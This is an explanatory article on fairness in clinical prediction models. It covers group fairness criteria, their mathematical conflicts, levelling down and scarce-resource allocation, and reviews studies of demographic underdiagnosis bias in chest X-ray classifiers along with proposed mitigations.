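# Fairness in clinical prediction: detecting disease and allocating scarce care

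## Two uses of prediction and the criteria for judging them fair

A clinical prediction model is a formula or machine-learning system that estimates a patient's chance of having or developing a condition or outcome. Doctors use these models to judge whether a feverish child needs a urine test or whether a patient should take a statin. Hospitals, insurers and transplant services use them to choose who gets a bed, a place on a care programme or a donated organ. Research on fairness in clinical prediction examines whether the models, and the decisions based on them, serve some groups of patients worse than others, and what to do about it. These groups are usually defined by race, sex, age or income.

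Prediction can inform detection decisions or access decisions, and the difference matters for fairness. In a detection decision, the doctor only has to find out what a patient has or needs. Giving one child a urine test, for example, takes nothing from another child. In an access decision, such as choosing who receives a liver, giving it to one patient means refusing it to another.

A fairness intervention is a change to a model, a label (the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict), a threshold or an allocation rule, made to reduce a difference between groups. An intervention that makes sense for access decisions can cause harm in detection decisions. An example with 200 patients shows why, but it requires some definitions first.

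### From a risk to a decision

Diagnostic models estimate the chance that a patient has a condition now, while prognostic models estimate the chance that an outcome will follow within a set period. *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2025), a review of how researchers measure fairness, uses this standard division. Both kinds of model output a probability. To turn that into a decision, somebody has to choose a decision threshold, the predicted risk above which a patient is offered a test, a treatment or a place.

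UTICalc, a calculator for urinary tract infection in feverish children under two, uses two risk thresholds, as described in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026). Children that young cannot produce a urine sample on request, so getting one quickly requires a catheter, which is uncomfortable. A first model estimates the risk from facts such as age, sex and height of fever, and the calculator recommends a catheter if the risk is 2% or more. A second model adds the urine results, and the calculator recommends antibiotics if the risk is 5% or more. With the 2% threshold, the 2018 version detected about 95% of infections but also recommended a catheter for about 65% of the children who had no infection. A threshold that low makes sense only if a missed infection is much worse than an unnecessary catheter, and thresholds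 for detection decisions should be set by weighing such harms.

Kent, Paulus and colleagues wrote *When predictions are used to allocate scarce health care resources* (2020) early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when hospitals feared running out of ventilators. They say that when a patient and a doctor decide together, the right threshold is the risk at which the patient finds the options equally good. When there are too few ventilators, capacity sets the threshold instead. They infer that for deciding who gets access, ranking patients correctly matters more than estimating each patient's risk accurately.

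When patients are ranked for scarce care by predicted risk, overstating everyone's risk by the same proportion does not change their order. If a model overstates the risk of only one group, members of that group move ahead of sicker people from other groups, so the accuracy of the percentages matters.

### The measures and the criteria

In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, 20 are ill, and a test flags 16 of the ill and 16 of the healthy. The 16 flagged ill patients are true positives (TP) and the other 4 ill patients are false negatives (FN). The 16 flagged healthy patients are false positives (FP) and the other 64 are true negatives (TN). Three measures can be calculated from these counts.

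- Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of ill patients whom the test flags. Here it is 16/20, or 80%. Machine-learning papers call it recall or the true positive rate.
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of healthy patients whom the test flags. Here it is 16/80, or 20%. Specificity is the remainder, 80%.
- Positive predictive value = TP / (TP + FP), the chance that a flagged patient is ill. Here it is 16/32, or 50%.

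Calibration concerns the predicted risk, before anyone applies a threshold. A model is well calibrated if about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk have the outcome, and likewise for every other predicted risk.

Group fairness criteria require a measure of this kind to be equal across groups. Gao, Chou and colleagues (2024) formally define the main ones in *What is Fair?*, and the table below restates their definitions for two groups, a and b. D = 1 means the model flags the patient, Y = 1 means the patient has the outcome, and S is the predicted risk. The table also includes max-min fairness for comparison, although it does not require equality.

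| Criterion | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | P(D=1 given a) = P(D=1 given b) | Equal rates of selection, whatever the rates of illness |
| Equal opportunity | P(D=1 given Y=1, a) = P(D=1 given Y=1, b) | Equal sensitivity |
| Equalised odds | Equal opportunity, and P(D=1 given Y=0, a) = P(D=1 given Y=0, b) | Equal sensitivity and equal false positive rates |
| Predictive parity | P(Y=1 given D=1, a) = P(Y=1 given D=1, b) | Equal positive predictive value |
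| Calibration within groups | P(Y=1 given S=s, g) = s, for every risk s and each group g | A 20% risk means 20% in every group |
| Max-min fairness | Choose the model h with the largest value of min over g of u(g, h) | The worst-served group does as well as it can |

In the last row, u(g, h) stands for how well model h serves group g, and the choice of measure matters a great deal. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, use the error rate, so their version minimises the largest error rate in any group. They warn that if only missed cases count, a model that flags everybody satisfies the criterion while being useless, because it misses no cases in any group. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, use the share of a group's members who are ill and also receive one of the scarce places. Because the number of places is fixed, a model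 cannot satisfy this version by flagging everyone.

Gao and colleagues find that health researchers seldom apply demographic parity, because rates of illness differ between groups (multiple sclerosis is more common in women) and a model that has to ignore the difference loses accuracy. Equal opportunity suits cases where a missed diagnosis is the worst error. They also cite a team that applied equalised odds to rapid Covid-19 screening in emergency departments, because missed infections leave patients unmonitored and false alarms lead to needless tests. Matos and colleagues nevertheless call equalised odds "inadvisable" as a measure, because merging two error rates in one figure obscures both. They prefer to see sensitivity and the false positive rate reported side by side. They counted 62 fairness metrics in 41 papers. Eighteen of the metrics came from work on healthcare, and only one measured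 whether decisions left patients better off.

### Where an intervention can enter

There are three points at which a developer or a hospital can intervene, which Anderson and colleagues list as before, during and after training.

Before training, the developer can change the data by adding patients from a group with too few records, correcting measurements, or replacing a label that means different things in different groups (label bias). During training, the developer can add a constraint or penalty that narrows the gap between groups but lowers overall accuracy somewhat. After training, a hospital can keep the model and change how its output is used, for example by setting a separate threshold for each group or reserving places.

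Bachmat and Livni Navon build on an earlier proof about predictors that are calibrated within a rich enough set of overlapping subgroups. A hospital that starts from such a predictor can impose fairness and capacity limits afterwards and do about as well as if the limits had been there from the start. It can therefore estimate how ill each patient is separately from deciding who gets a place.

### Why the criteria conflict

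The criteria cannot all be met at once. This became widely known through a dispute over COMPAS, commercial software that predicts re-offending. In 2016 journalists examined more than 7,000 arrests in the United States and showed that COMPAS gave higher scores to Black defendants than to white ones, even among people who did not go on to re-offend. The developers replied that a given score meant a similar chance of re-offending in both groups. Both statements were true, and mathematicians soon proved that such a gap was unavoidable.

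Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, retell that history for doctors and give a medical version with round numbers. Their lower-risk group is the one above: 100 people, 20 of them ill. Their higher-risk group also has 100 people, but 30 are ill. The same test, with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, gives these results:

| | Lower-risk group (20 ill) | Higher-risk group (30 ill) |
|---|---|---|
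| Ill and flagged | 16 | 24 |
| Healthy and flagged | 16 | 14 |
| All flagged | 32 | 38 |
| Chance that a flagged patient is ill | 50% | about 63% |
| Chance that an unflagged patient is ill | about 6% | about 10% |

The test satisfies equalised odds exactly, but a patient who tests positive has a 50% chance of being ill in one group and a 63% chance in the other. A doctor who reads every positive result the same way will misjudge the risk for at least one group.

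Suppose the hospital wants positive and negative results to mean the same thing in both groups, without changing how well the test can separate ill people from healthy ones. It has to flag about 54 people in the higher-risk group instead of 38. The test then finds 27 of the 30 who are ill, but it also flags 27 of the 70 who are healthy. This raises the higher-risk group's false positive rate from 20% to about 39%, while the lower-risk group's stays at 20%.

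An equation from Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that no cleverer test would escape. Write p for the share of a group that is ill and PPV for the positive predictive value. Then

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity.

This gives 0.25 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.20 for the lower-risk group and 0.43 × 1 × 0.91, or about 0.39, for the higher-risk group after the change. If two groups have different p but the same PPV, they cannot also have the same false positive rate and the same sensitivity, unless the test never errs. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants re-offended, so a score with equal predictive value for both groups had to have unequal error rates.

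The proof concerns exact equality, which doctors rarely need. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell et al., 2023) reworks the same equation to allow a gap in each rate, and Gao and colleagues note that several criteria become compatible once small gaps are allowed. How much this helps depends on how much the groups' rates of illness differ. In Paulus and Kent's example, they differ by ten percentage points. A slightly lower threshold for the higher-risk group would find 25 of its 30 ill people and flag 17 of its 70 healthy people. Sensitivity would then differ between the groups by three percentage points and the false positive rate by four, but the probability of illness after a positive result would still be 60% in the higher-risk group and 50% in the other.

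Paulus and Kent point out that a well-calibrated model that uses one threshold for everyone never has the same sensitivity and specificity in two groups whose rates of illness differ. An auditor who finds a gap in sensitivity therefore has a reason to look for a fault in the model, but not proof of one.

### Polar and non-polar predictions

Paulus and Kent think the choice between conflicting criteria depends on what the prediction is for. They call a prediction polar when one end of the scale is always better for the person concerned. A prediction is positively polar when patients want a high score, as when hospitals use it to ration donor organs, intensive care or places on a disease-management programme. It is negatively polar when patients want a low score, because a high one leads to something unwelcome, such as involuntary commitment, quarantine or an investigation for child abuse.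 Many medical predictions are neither, and Paulus and Kent call these non-polar. For example, a patient deciding whether to take a statin is best served by an accurate estimate of risk, rather than a high or low one.

They argue that questions of justice arise where people make competing claims. The statin patient and the doctor want the same thing, so a fairness criterion has no dispute to settle. They conclude that an unbiased model is enough for non-polar predictions, but that polar ones raise questions of fairness even when the model is unbiased. They apply this distinction to race. Where race helps to predict an outcome and no other variable captures its effect, leaving it out of a non-polar model makes decisions worse for all groups, and often worst for minorities, because the model then mostly reflects the majority. Moving someone up or down a transplant list because of race is different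 and, in their view, raises the same objections as using race to refuse a loan.

This claim depends almost entirely on what "unbiased" means. Paulus and Kent use "bias" for faults in data, labels, sampling or design that make a model perform differently across groups. This definition has to be broader than poor calibration, because a model that gave every member of the lower-risk group its average risk of 20% would be perfectly calibrated for that group but would not help doctors identify who in it was ill. Paulus and Kent also concede that label bias is hard to find from the data alone, since the model would be checked against the same faulty labels. Finding it requires knowing how the hospital recorded the outcome.

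Matos and colleagues make the related point that a model may improve care for every group and still help one group less. They regard this as a possible wrong in itself, partly because the group that benefits least may be the first to lose its benefit as the model ages. Paulus and Kent could answer that the remedy is a better model for that group, and that constraining the other groups would not provide one. The two positions are compatible on this point.

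Comparing two versions of UTICalc tests whether a group criterion tracks what patients gain from a detection decision. The 2018 version used race as an input, and the 2022 version replaced it with the child's history of infection and the duration of the fever. Anderson and colleagues found that the newer version came significantly closer to equal opportunity between Black and other children. They then modeled each child's care with a decision tree (catheter or not, antibiotics or not, infection or not) and assigned a value to every end point. Average expected value was nearly unchanged, at 0.9504 for the older version and 0.9499 for the newer one, although many individual recommendations changed. Of 112 Black children, 27 gained a recommendation for a catheter and 7 lost one. Of the 180 other children, 8 gained one and 35 lost one.

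This is limited support for doubting that equal sensitivity is the right target in detection. The gap in expected value between the groups roughly halved, but in a comparison of this size that change was not distinguishable from chance (p = 0.44). The values also come from what insurers and patients pay, so the discomfort of a catheter counts only as far as the price reflects it.

Paulus and Kent admit that the line between polar and non-polar is not always easy to draw. Some formulas serve both purposes, such as their example of kidney function equations, which guide both drug doses and transplant lists. Their distinction also does not match exactly the one between detection and access. Access decisions are positively polar, but a screening programme for child abuse is polar even though nothing is scarce.

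### What scarcity changes

In the two groups of 100, the test flags 32 people in the lower-risk group and 38 in the higher-risk group. If the hospital can follow up all 70, it finds 40 of the 50 ill people. If it instead followed up fewer patients from one group, for the sake of some equality between the two, the ill people among those dropped would go undiagnosed and nobody in the other group would benefit.

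Suppose the hospital has only 35 places. The test gives only a flag or no flag, so the hospital can't tell flagged patients in the same group apart. A flagged patient has a 63% chance of being ill in the higher-risk group and a 50% chance in the lower-risk group, so a hospital that wants to reach as many ill people as possible gives all 35 places to flagged patients in the higher-risk group. This reaches about 22 ill people, but none of the 20 ill people in the lower-risk group has any chance of a place.

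Alternatively, the hospital can choose half of the flagged patients in each group by lottery. The lower-risk group gets 16 places, which reach 8 ill people, and the higher-risk group gets 19, which reach 12. That is 40% of the ill people in each group, so the lottery satisfies equal opportunity. Other criteria would give a different division of places. The figures below are averages over many draws.

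| Rule for the 35 places | Places (lower-risk / higher-risk) | Ill people reached (lower-risk / higher-risk) | Total reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the most ill people | 0 / 35 | 0 / 22.1 | 22.1 |
| Equal opportunity | 16 / 19 | 8 / 12 | 20 |
| Demographic parity | 17.5 / 17.5 | 8.8 / 11.1 | 19.8 |
| Max-min, on ill people reached per 100 members | 19.5 / 15.5 | 9.8 / 9.8 | 19.5 |

Equal treatment provides care to about two fewer ill people out of 22, and arithmetic alone cannot determine whether that is too many. Someone who cares only about the total will object that two people went without care for the sake of a ratio. Someone who favors equal treatment will reply that the first rule excludes 20 ill people because they belong to a group with less illness, which none of them chose. Whichever view is right, each place taken from the higher-risk group goes to someone in the lower-risk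 group, and some of those people are ill and benefit.

### Levelling down

Levelling down means closing a gap between groups by making the better-served group worse off without making anyone better off. It can easily happen when care is not scarce. If the hospital can again follow up everyone, and an improved test now finds 27 of the 30 ill people in the higher-risk group while the lower-risk group's test still finds 16 of 20, sensitivity is 90% in the first group and 80% in the second. The hospital can restore equal opportunity by ignoring one in nine of the higher-risk group's flags, chosen at random, but three more ill people then go undiagnosed and the lower-risk group gains nothing. With 35 places, the same cut would have freed places for other patients.

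*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) describes a hypothetical model of lung cancer risk that misses more cancers in Black patients than in white ones. Its developers can first reclassify as high risk some of the Black patients about whom the model is least certain. This finds more cancers but causes more false alarms, which is worthwhile up to a point. Beyond that point a gap remains, and the developers can close it only by reclassifying some white patients as low risk. More cancers in white patients then go undetected, and no Black patient is better off.

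Requiring equal sensitivity can lower sensitivity for the better-served group even if no developer intends it. The requirement sets no level, so 5% in both groups satisfies it as well as 95% does. Developers usually pick the most accurate model that meets the requirement. Reclassifying patients near the threshold reduces accuracy least, because their predictions were uncertain anyway, so the way to equalize sensitivity with the least loss of accuracy is to raise it somewhat in the worse-served group and lower it somewhat in the better-served group. Raising the worse-served group to the other group's original level would mean overriding more certain predictions. Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern when they ran the standard examples of two popular fairness toolkits.

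Philosophers debated the levelling-down objection long before fairness toolkits existed. It is directed at strict egalitarians, who hold that equality is good in itself and count nothing else. On that view, abolishing public housing would improve a city in one respect, because everyone would then have the same amount of it. Many egalitarians avoid the objection because they also value welfare. Instead of aiming for equality, prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for the worse off, and sufficientarians want everyone above a decent minimum. Mittelstadt and colleagues do not take a side in this general dispute. They argue that a developer who enforces a group criterion adopts the strictest form of egalitarianism by default, usually without defending it.

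They also note that theories of distributive justice mostly deal with scarce goods that one person's use takes away from others. A correct diagnosis is not such a good, which is why the objection is so strong in detection. It is much weaker for organs or ventilators, where one group's loss makes another's gain possible. Real services can fall between these cases, since a scan with no waiting list today may have one next winter. Flagging fewer healthy people in the better-served group also spares them needless tests, and that benefit should be counted.

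Some alternatives narrow gaps only by improving results for worse-served groups. Diana and colleagues show that under max-min fairness no group has a higher error rate than it would under equal error rates, and some may have a lower one. They name medical care among the settings where this may be preferable. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates, such as a sensitivity that every group must reach, and leave groups above the minimum alone. Matos and colleagues also want a minimum acceptable performance for all groups rather than parity regardless of the consequences. Someone still has to choose the minimum, and reaching it usually means more false alarms for the worse-served group.

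In access decisions, by contrast, the risk is that redistribution can waste scarce places. Bachmat and Livni Navon study models that predict illness well in one group and badly in another, perhaps because one group has thinner medical records. For example, there might be 20 places for two groups of 100, each with 20 ill people. In the well-recorded group, the model can pick out 20 patients of whom 16 are ill. In the poorly recorded group, it does no better than chance, so 20 patients would include about 4 who are ill. Reaching as many ill people as possible means giving every place to the well-recorded group. Equal opportunity, which here gives the same result as max-min fairness, gives 4 places to the well-recorded group and 16 to the other. This reaches about 3 ill people in each group, so the total falls from 16 to between 6 and 7.

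Bachmat and Livni Navon call the ratio between such totals the price of fairness. They prove that it has no upper limit under equal opportunity or max-min fairness, because the worse a model predicts illness in one group, the more places that group receives and the fewer of those places go to ill people. They propose two milder rules. Proportional fairness maximises the product of the groups' benefits, weighted by size, and achievable equal opportunity compares each group's result with what it would get if it received all the places. For two groups of equal size, both rules reach at least half of the greatest possible number of ill people. In this example, both split the places evenly and reach 10 ill people.

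## Chest X-ray classifiers: equalising accuracy when detecting abnormalities

A chest X-ray classifier is a neural network that uses an X-ray to estimate the chance that a patient has each of several conditions, such as a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) or fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion). Many classifiers also estimate the chance of "no finding", meaning the X-ray shows no disease. Labelling an X-ray is normally a detection decision.

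For the "no finding" label, a false positive is an ill patient whom the classifier labels as healthy, an error researchers call underdiagnosis. The underdiagnosis rate is the share of ill patients who get the "no finding" label, so at a rate of 20% the classifier detects something wrong in the other 80%.

### Which ill patients the classifiers miss

*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) trained classifiers on three public collections of X-rays and compared how often they missed disease in different groups of patients. The collections came from a Boston hospital (MIMIC-CXR, with 371,858 images), Stanford Hospital (CheXpert, 223,648) and the US National Institutes of Health (ChestX-ray14, 112,120). In the Boston data, the classifiers missed disease more often in women, Black and Hispanic patients,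 patients under 20, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. The rates were often higher still for patients in two of these groups. In the NIH data, the classifiers missed disease most often in men and patients over 80. However, the NIH test set had only 37 "no finding" images from patients over 80, and the NIH hospital admits only people with illnesses its institutes are studying.

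The classifiers wrongly called fewer healthy patients ill in the groups with more underdiagnosis. If they were simply less accurate for these groups, they would make more errors of both kinds, so Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues concluded that the classifiers lean towards calling these patients healthy.

Differences in how common disease is could produce the same pattern of underdiagnosis. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) reports that 63% of Boston X-rays from patients aged 18 to 40 were labelled "no finding", compared with 23% from those over 80. The figures were 43% for women and 37% for men, and 44% for Black patients and 35% for white patients. In each comparison, the group that the classifiers underdiagnose more has more normal X-rays. As Paulus and Kent noted, a well-calibrated model with one threshold for everyone will then differ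 in sensitivity, missing a larger share of ill patients in the group with more normal X-rays.

Zhang and colleagues found no other problems with the predictions for Black patients. Neither AUC (area under the curve) nor calibration error differed significantly between Black and white patients. AUC, their measure of accuracy, is the chance that a classifier ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

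Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also calculated the chance that a patient with a "no finding" result is ill. This chance was lower for women than for men, and lower for younger patients than for older ones. A "no finding" result is therefore more likely to be correct for a woman, although an ill woman is more likely than an ill man to receive one.

This does not show that the classifiers are fair, because their labels come from doctors' reports. If doctors overlook disease in some groups, the reports will label too many of those groups' X-rays as normal, and a classifier trained on the reports can repeat or amplify the error. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, a review from June 2026, also cites a test by Glocker and colleagues that subtracted the false positive rate from sensitivity, so that trading one kind of error for the other would partly cancel out. By this measure, performance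 on pleural effusion was still 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients than the average across groups.

The problem persists in newer models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested CheXzero, which learned from X-rays paired with radiologists' written reports rather than from images labelled by condition. On 666 CheXpert images, it matched or beat three radiologists at recognising three conditions, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.94. But its rates of missed disease differed more between demographic groups than the radiologists' did, especially between white men and Black women.

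The comparison by race rests on small numbers. Black patients account for about 5% of CheXpert, so 666 images with the same mix would include about 36 from Black patients. The evidence on age is much broader. Of the 48 findings the team examined in a Spanish collection of 39,053 images, 45 showed a gap of more than 20 percentage points between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40.

Yang and colleagues suspect that the model uses a patient's age, sex or race as a shortcut, for example by treating youth as evidence of health. A simple classifier they trained on CheXzero's internal representation of 480 images could recognise women with an AUC of 0.92 and Black patients with an AUC of 0.78. Radiologists viewing the same images identified race little better than chance. The gaps also extend beyond research models. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems*,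 a systematic review from August 2026, found that several systems used in radiology perform differently across racial and ethnic groups in the United States.

### A penalty for unequal errors

Zhang and colleagues tested whether better training could close such gaps. Using the Boston and Stanford collections, they trained separate classifiers for "no finding", pneumothorax and fracture. They grouped patients by sex, race and ethnicity, and four age bands. They compared nine training methods with ordinary training, which minimises the average error over all images.

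| Aim | Methods | How they work |
|---|---|---|
| Simple adjustment | Data balancing; one model per group | Show the classifier equal numbers of images from each group, or train each group's classifier separately |
| Equalised odds | Adversarial training, MMDMatch, MeanMatch, FairALM | Penalise or constrain differences in how the classifier scores groups that have the same true label |
| Better results for the worst-served | GroupDRO, ARL, JTT | Give more weight to groups or images on which the classifier does badly |

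The penalty methods change the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = prediction error + λ × difference between groups.

MeanMatch measures the difference by comparing each group's average score with the average for everyone, among patients with the same true label. For example, among ill patients the average predicted chance of "no finding" might be 30% for the young, 15% for the old and 20% overall. The penalty grows with each group's distance from the overall average, here 10 and 5 points, and a similar term covers healthy patients. MMDMatch compares the full distribution of scores, while adversarial training adds a second network that predicts the patient's group from the score and the true label. The weight λ controls the trade-off between prediction error and the size of the difference. At λ = 0, all three methods reduce to data balancing.

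As the penalty weight λ rose, the gaps in sensitivity and specificity between groups shrank to zero, so the classifiers reached equalised odds. But no group did better overall. Any rise in a group's sensitivity came with a fall in its specificity, and AUC fell and calibration error rose for every group. This happened because a classifier can satisfy the penalty by giving everybody nearly the same score. The groups' scores then match almost perfectly, but doctors learn almost nothing from them.

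When the researchers instead chose the settings that gave the worst-served group its highest AUC, λ was small and the gaps remained. None of the methods designed to help the worst-served group beat simple data balancing on any measure, and ARL and JTT seemed to do worse.

The loss of calibration matters even to a doctor who cares only about her own patient. If she orders a scan whenever the predicted risk exceeds 10%, but the penalty has distorted the predictions, she will actually order scans at some other level of risk, which may differ between groups. Zhang and colleagues therefore doubt that decisions based on such a model would match clinical guidelines or patients' preferences.

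They recommend a model in which no group can do better without another doing worse. They also warn that "not all gaps need to be corrected", since X-rays of older patients with several illnesses may be harder to read. They argue for max-min fairness partly because a developer can always make a max-min model equal across groups by degrading its performance for the better-served ones, while turning an equal model into a max-min one is much harder.

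### Ten collections and a proposal

Zhang and colleagues studied only chest X-rays. In *MEDFAIR*, Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) compared eleven training methods, including ordinary training, on ten collections of medical images. The collections included X-rays, photographs of skin and eyes, and scans of the brain, heart and lungs, and ranged in size from 110 brain scans to 370,955 X-rays. The team trained over 7,000 models and ranked the methods on overall AUC, the AUC of the worst-served group, and the AUC gap between the best- and worst-served groups.

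No method was significantly better than ordinary training on any of the three, either on images from the same source or from elsewhere. SWAD, a method that aims for general robustness and ignores demographic groups, ranked first on overall and worst-group AUC, but its lead was not significant. Ranking tests like these can miss small improvements, so the result does not prove that the methods are equally good.

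How the researchers chose among finished models made more difference. Developers usually train many versions of a model and keep the one with the best overall accuracy. Zong and colleagues also tried keeping the version that performed best for its worst-served group, considering only versions in which no group could gain without another losing. This significantly raised the worst-served group's AUC without significantly lowering overall AUC.

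SWAD often improved results for every group while widening the gap between them. That is progress under max-min fairness but not under group fairness, and Zong and colleagues suggest choosing between the two according to the use. For diagnosis, they would put max-min fairness first, because doctors have a duty to do good and avoid harm, and lowering one group's accuracy helps nobody. For zero-sum allocation, such as assigning scarce intensive care beds, they would put group fairness first.

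The proposal follows the distinction between detection and access, but its measure of group fairness does not suit access well. It uses the gap in AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients within each group. A model could have the same AUC in two groups and still give every member of one group a lower score, leaving that group with hardly any beds. The comparison between members of different groups matters most for allocation, and AUC within each group does not measure it.

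### When the classifier moves to another hospital

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on the Boston data, using six training methods for four labels. When they tested the models on other Boston images, several methods closed most of the gaps with little loss in AUC, a more hopeful result than Zhang and colleagues found. With ordinary training, the rate of missed enlarged hearts differed by about 20 percentage points between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40, and some of the other methods nearly removed this gap.

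The two teams' different methods probably explain much of the disagreement. Yang and colleagues looked at one error rate for each label and chose the best compromises from many models, while Zhang and colleagues increased a penalty until both error rates were equal across groups. In both studies, smaller gaps in error rates came with worse calibration. In the 2024 study, "no finding" models with smaller gaps in underdiagnosis had larger gaps in calibration between groups and did worse on two other common measures of accuracy.

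The gains also often disappeared at other hospitals. Yang and colleagues tested the Boston models on X-rays from five other collections in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. In five of 16 combinations of label and patient characteristic, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in three more the gaps in Boston and elsewhere were only weakly related. Overall accuracy, however, carried over well to the other collections.

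One model trained at Stanford underdiagnosed women and men at almost the same rate. On the Boston images, its underdiagnosis rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, creating a gap of 3.2 points. A developer's assurance that a model is fair is therefore weak evidence that it will be fair at the hospital that buys it. When the study appeared, the US Food and Drug Administration did not require testing on outside data.

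Yang and colleagues found that models whose internal representations contained the least information about age, sex and race had smaller gaps at other hospitals. This was a better guide than the size of the gap at the original hospital. Later work gives some support to removing this information. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) took X-ray representations from existing models and erased the information that a simple linear classifier could use to recover sex, race or age. This reduced the gaps in underdiagnosis between age groups. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) describes a system that edits the images. The system narrowed the difference in AUC between the sexes only slightly, from 0.031 to 0.026, and left the difference between age groups unchanged. Its developers suggest asking clinicians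 and patients how much editing they would accept.

Removing demographic information from a model can also do harm. In *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications*, Ferrante and Echeveste (2024) note that a model may need this information when a disease really is more common in one group. They cite work suggesting that removing it could worsen predictions for historically marginalised patients in particular. Yang and colleagues make a similar exception for characteristics that help cause a disease, such as sex in breast cancer.

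### Levelling down and the value of equality

Ferrante and Echeveste use a coin toss to show that the gap in accuracy between groups can shrink because a classifier gets worse for both. Suppose a classifier detects disease in 90% of ill patients in one group and 80% in another. If the hospital replaces half of the classifier's answers with coin tosses, sensitivity falls to 70% and 65%, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 5. If it replaces them all, sensitivity is 50% in both groups and the gap disappears. A method for reducing the gap should therefore at least do better than replacing answers at random.

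Zhang and colleagues' results are worse than the usual pattern of levelling down, in which the worse-served group at least gains something. Mittelstadt and colleagues explain that a method may reduce gaps simply because the model has become worse for everyone, particularly if developers do not check error rates on images the model has not seen. They cite Zietlow and colleagues, who found that most fairness methods for computer vision reduced average sensitivity in every group.

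Equality matters for reasons other than its effect on each patient's diagnosis. If a hospital knowingly uses a classifier that misses more disease in Black patients, those patients may reasonably conclude that the hospital cares less about them, even if the classifier has improved their care. Mittelstadt and colleagues count stigma, loss of solidarity and a lack of equal concern as real harms, but they argue that levelling down adds to them. Withholding a diagnosis from a white patient does not show concern for a Black patient, and people may blame the disadvantaged group for the loss.

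Mittelstadt and colleagues also consider levelling down as a means of social change. One might argue that if well-served patients faced the same error rate as everyone else, they would have more reason to demand a better system. This cannot be ruled out in principle, but it requires evidence that these patients would press for change and that the improvement would justify the diagnoses missed in the meantime. Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that developers do not collect or report the evidence needed to justify levelling down, and could rarely justify it in practice.

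They instead propose minimum rate constraints, which require the classifier to reach a sensitivity of at least r for every group. If its sensitivity is 90% for one group and 80% for another, equal opportunity could lead a developer to settle on 85% for both. With r = 85%, the developer has to raise the second group's sensitivity to 85% but has no reason to lower the first's. If no version of the classifier can reach r without too many false alarms, that is a reason to collect better data or not to use the classifier. In the example, the groups would still differ by five percentage points, which someone who thinks equality matters in itself will regard as a loss.

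Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that measuring gaps can give a useful warning that something is wrong, but they object to choosing a model because its gap is small. They also criticise reporting only the difference between two groups, since it hides whether one group improved or the other got worse. Ferrante and Echeveste likewise ask researchers to publish results for every group along with the average. Equalised odds is still a common measure. *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026), for example, combines the gap in equalised odds across eight groups with accuracy in a single score.

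### Raising accuracy for the worst-served group

Another approach is to add synthetic images to the training data. Rehman, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance*, adapted an image generator to produce X-rays from short patient descriptions, such as a 62-year-old white man with an enlarged heart. They made about 84,000 images, 6,000 for each label, and included demographic details for about a tenth of them. Adding these images to the real ones raised one classifier's AUC from 0.818 to 0.841 on the Stanford data and from 0.813 to 0.821 on the Boston data. In a separate test, increasing the share of synthetic images from zero to 100% raised AUC from 0.911 to 0.932 and reduced the gap between racial groups from 0.062 to 0.010.

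These gains do not come from levelling down, since average accuracy rose as the gaps narrowed. But the team took its real test images from the same collections as the training images, so the results do not show whether the gaps would also be smaller at another hospital.

The same paper also shows why the choice of criterion matters. It compares the classifier trained with synthetic images with several others, including an existing model called MedCLIP. The AUCs by race were:

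| Patients | Classifier trained with synthetic images | MedCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.895 | 0.958 |
| Black | 0.888 | 0.925 |
| White | 0.902 | 0.904 |
| Largest gap | 0.014 | 0.054 |

The classifier trained with synthetic images is fairer when judged by the gap between groups, but MedCLIP is fairer under max-min fairness because its worst-served group has an AUC of 0.904, compared with 0.888 for the other model's. MedCLIP also has a higher AUC in every group by sex and age, so it is hard to see why any patient should prefer the model with the smaller gap for labelling X-rays.

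Other methods adjust the last steps, after the network has processed the image. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports that bias fell most when researchers retrained only the final stage of the classifier, using many small decision trees, and also selected the most useful additional images for training. The improvement held for all groups on both the Boston and Stanford data, including when the classifier was moved from one to the other.

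Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, studied rare findings and changed how a classifier's scores are converted into decisions. The share of rare findings the classifier missed fell from 87% to 74%, and this share also fell for the worst-served group by sex, age, race and insurance. Missing about three-quarters of rare findings is still poor performance, so equalising the classifier's errors would be a strange priority.

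These methods all require identifying the worst-served group, and which group that is depends on the measure. At a single threshold, the classifiers in the Boston data missed disease most often in the youngest patients, but Zhang and colleagues found by far the lowest AUC among the oldest. A developer applying max-min fairness will therefore try to help the youngest patients if the measure is missed disease and the oldest if it is AUC.

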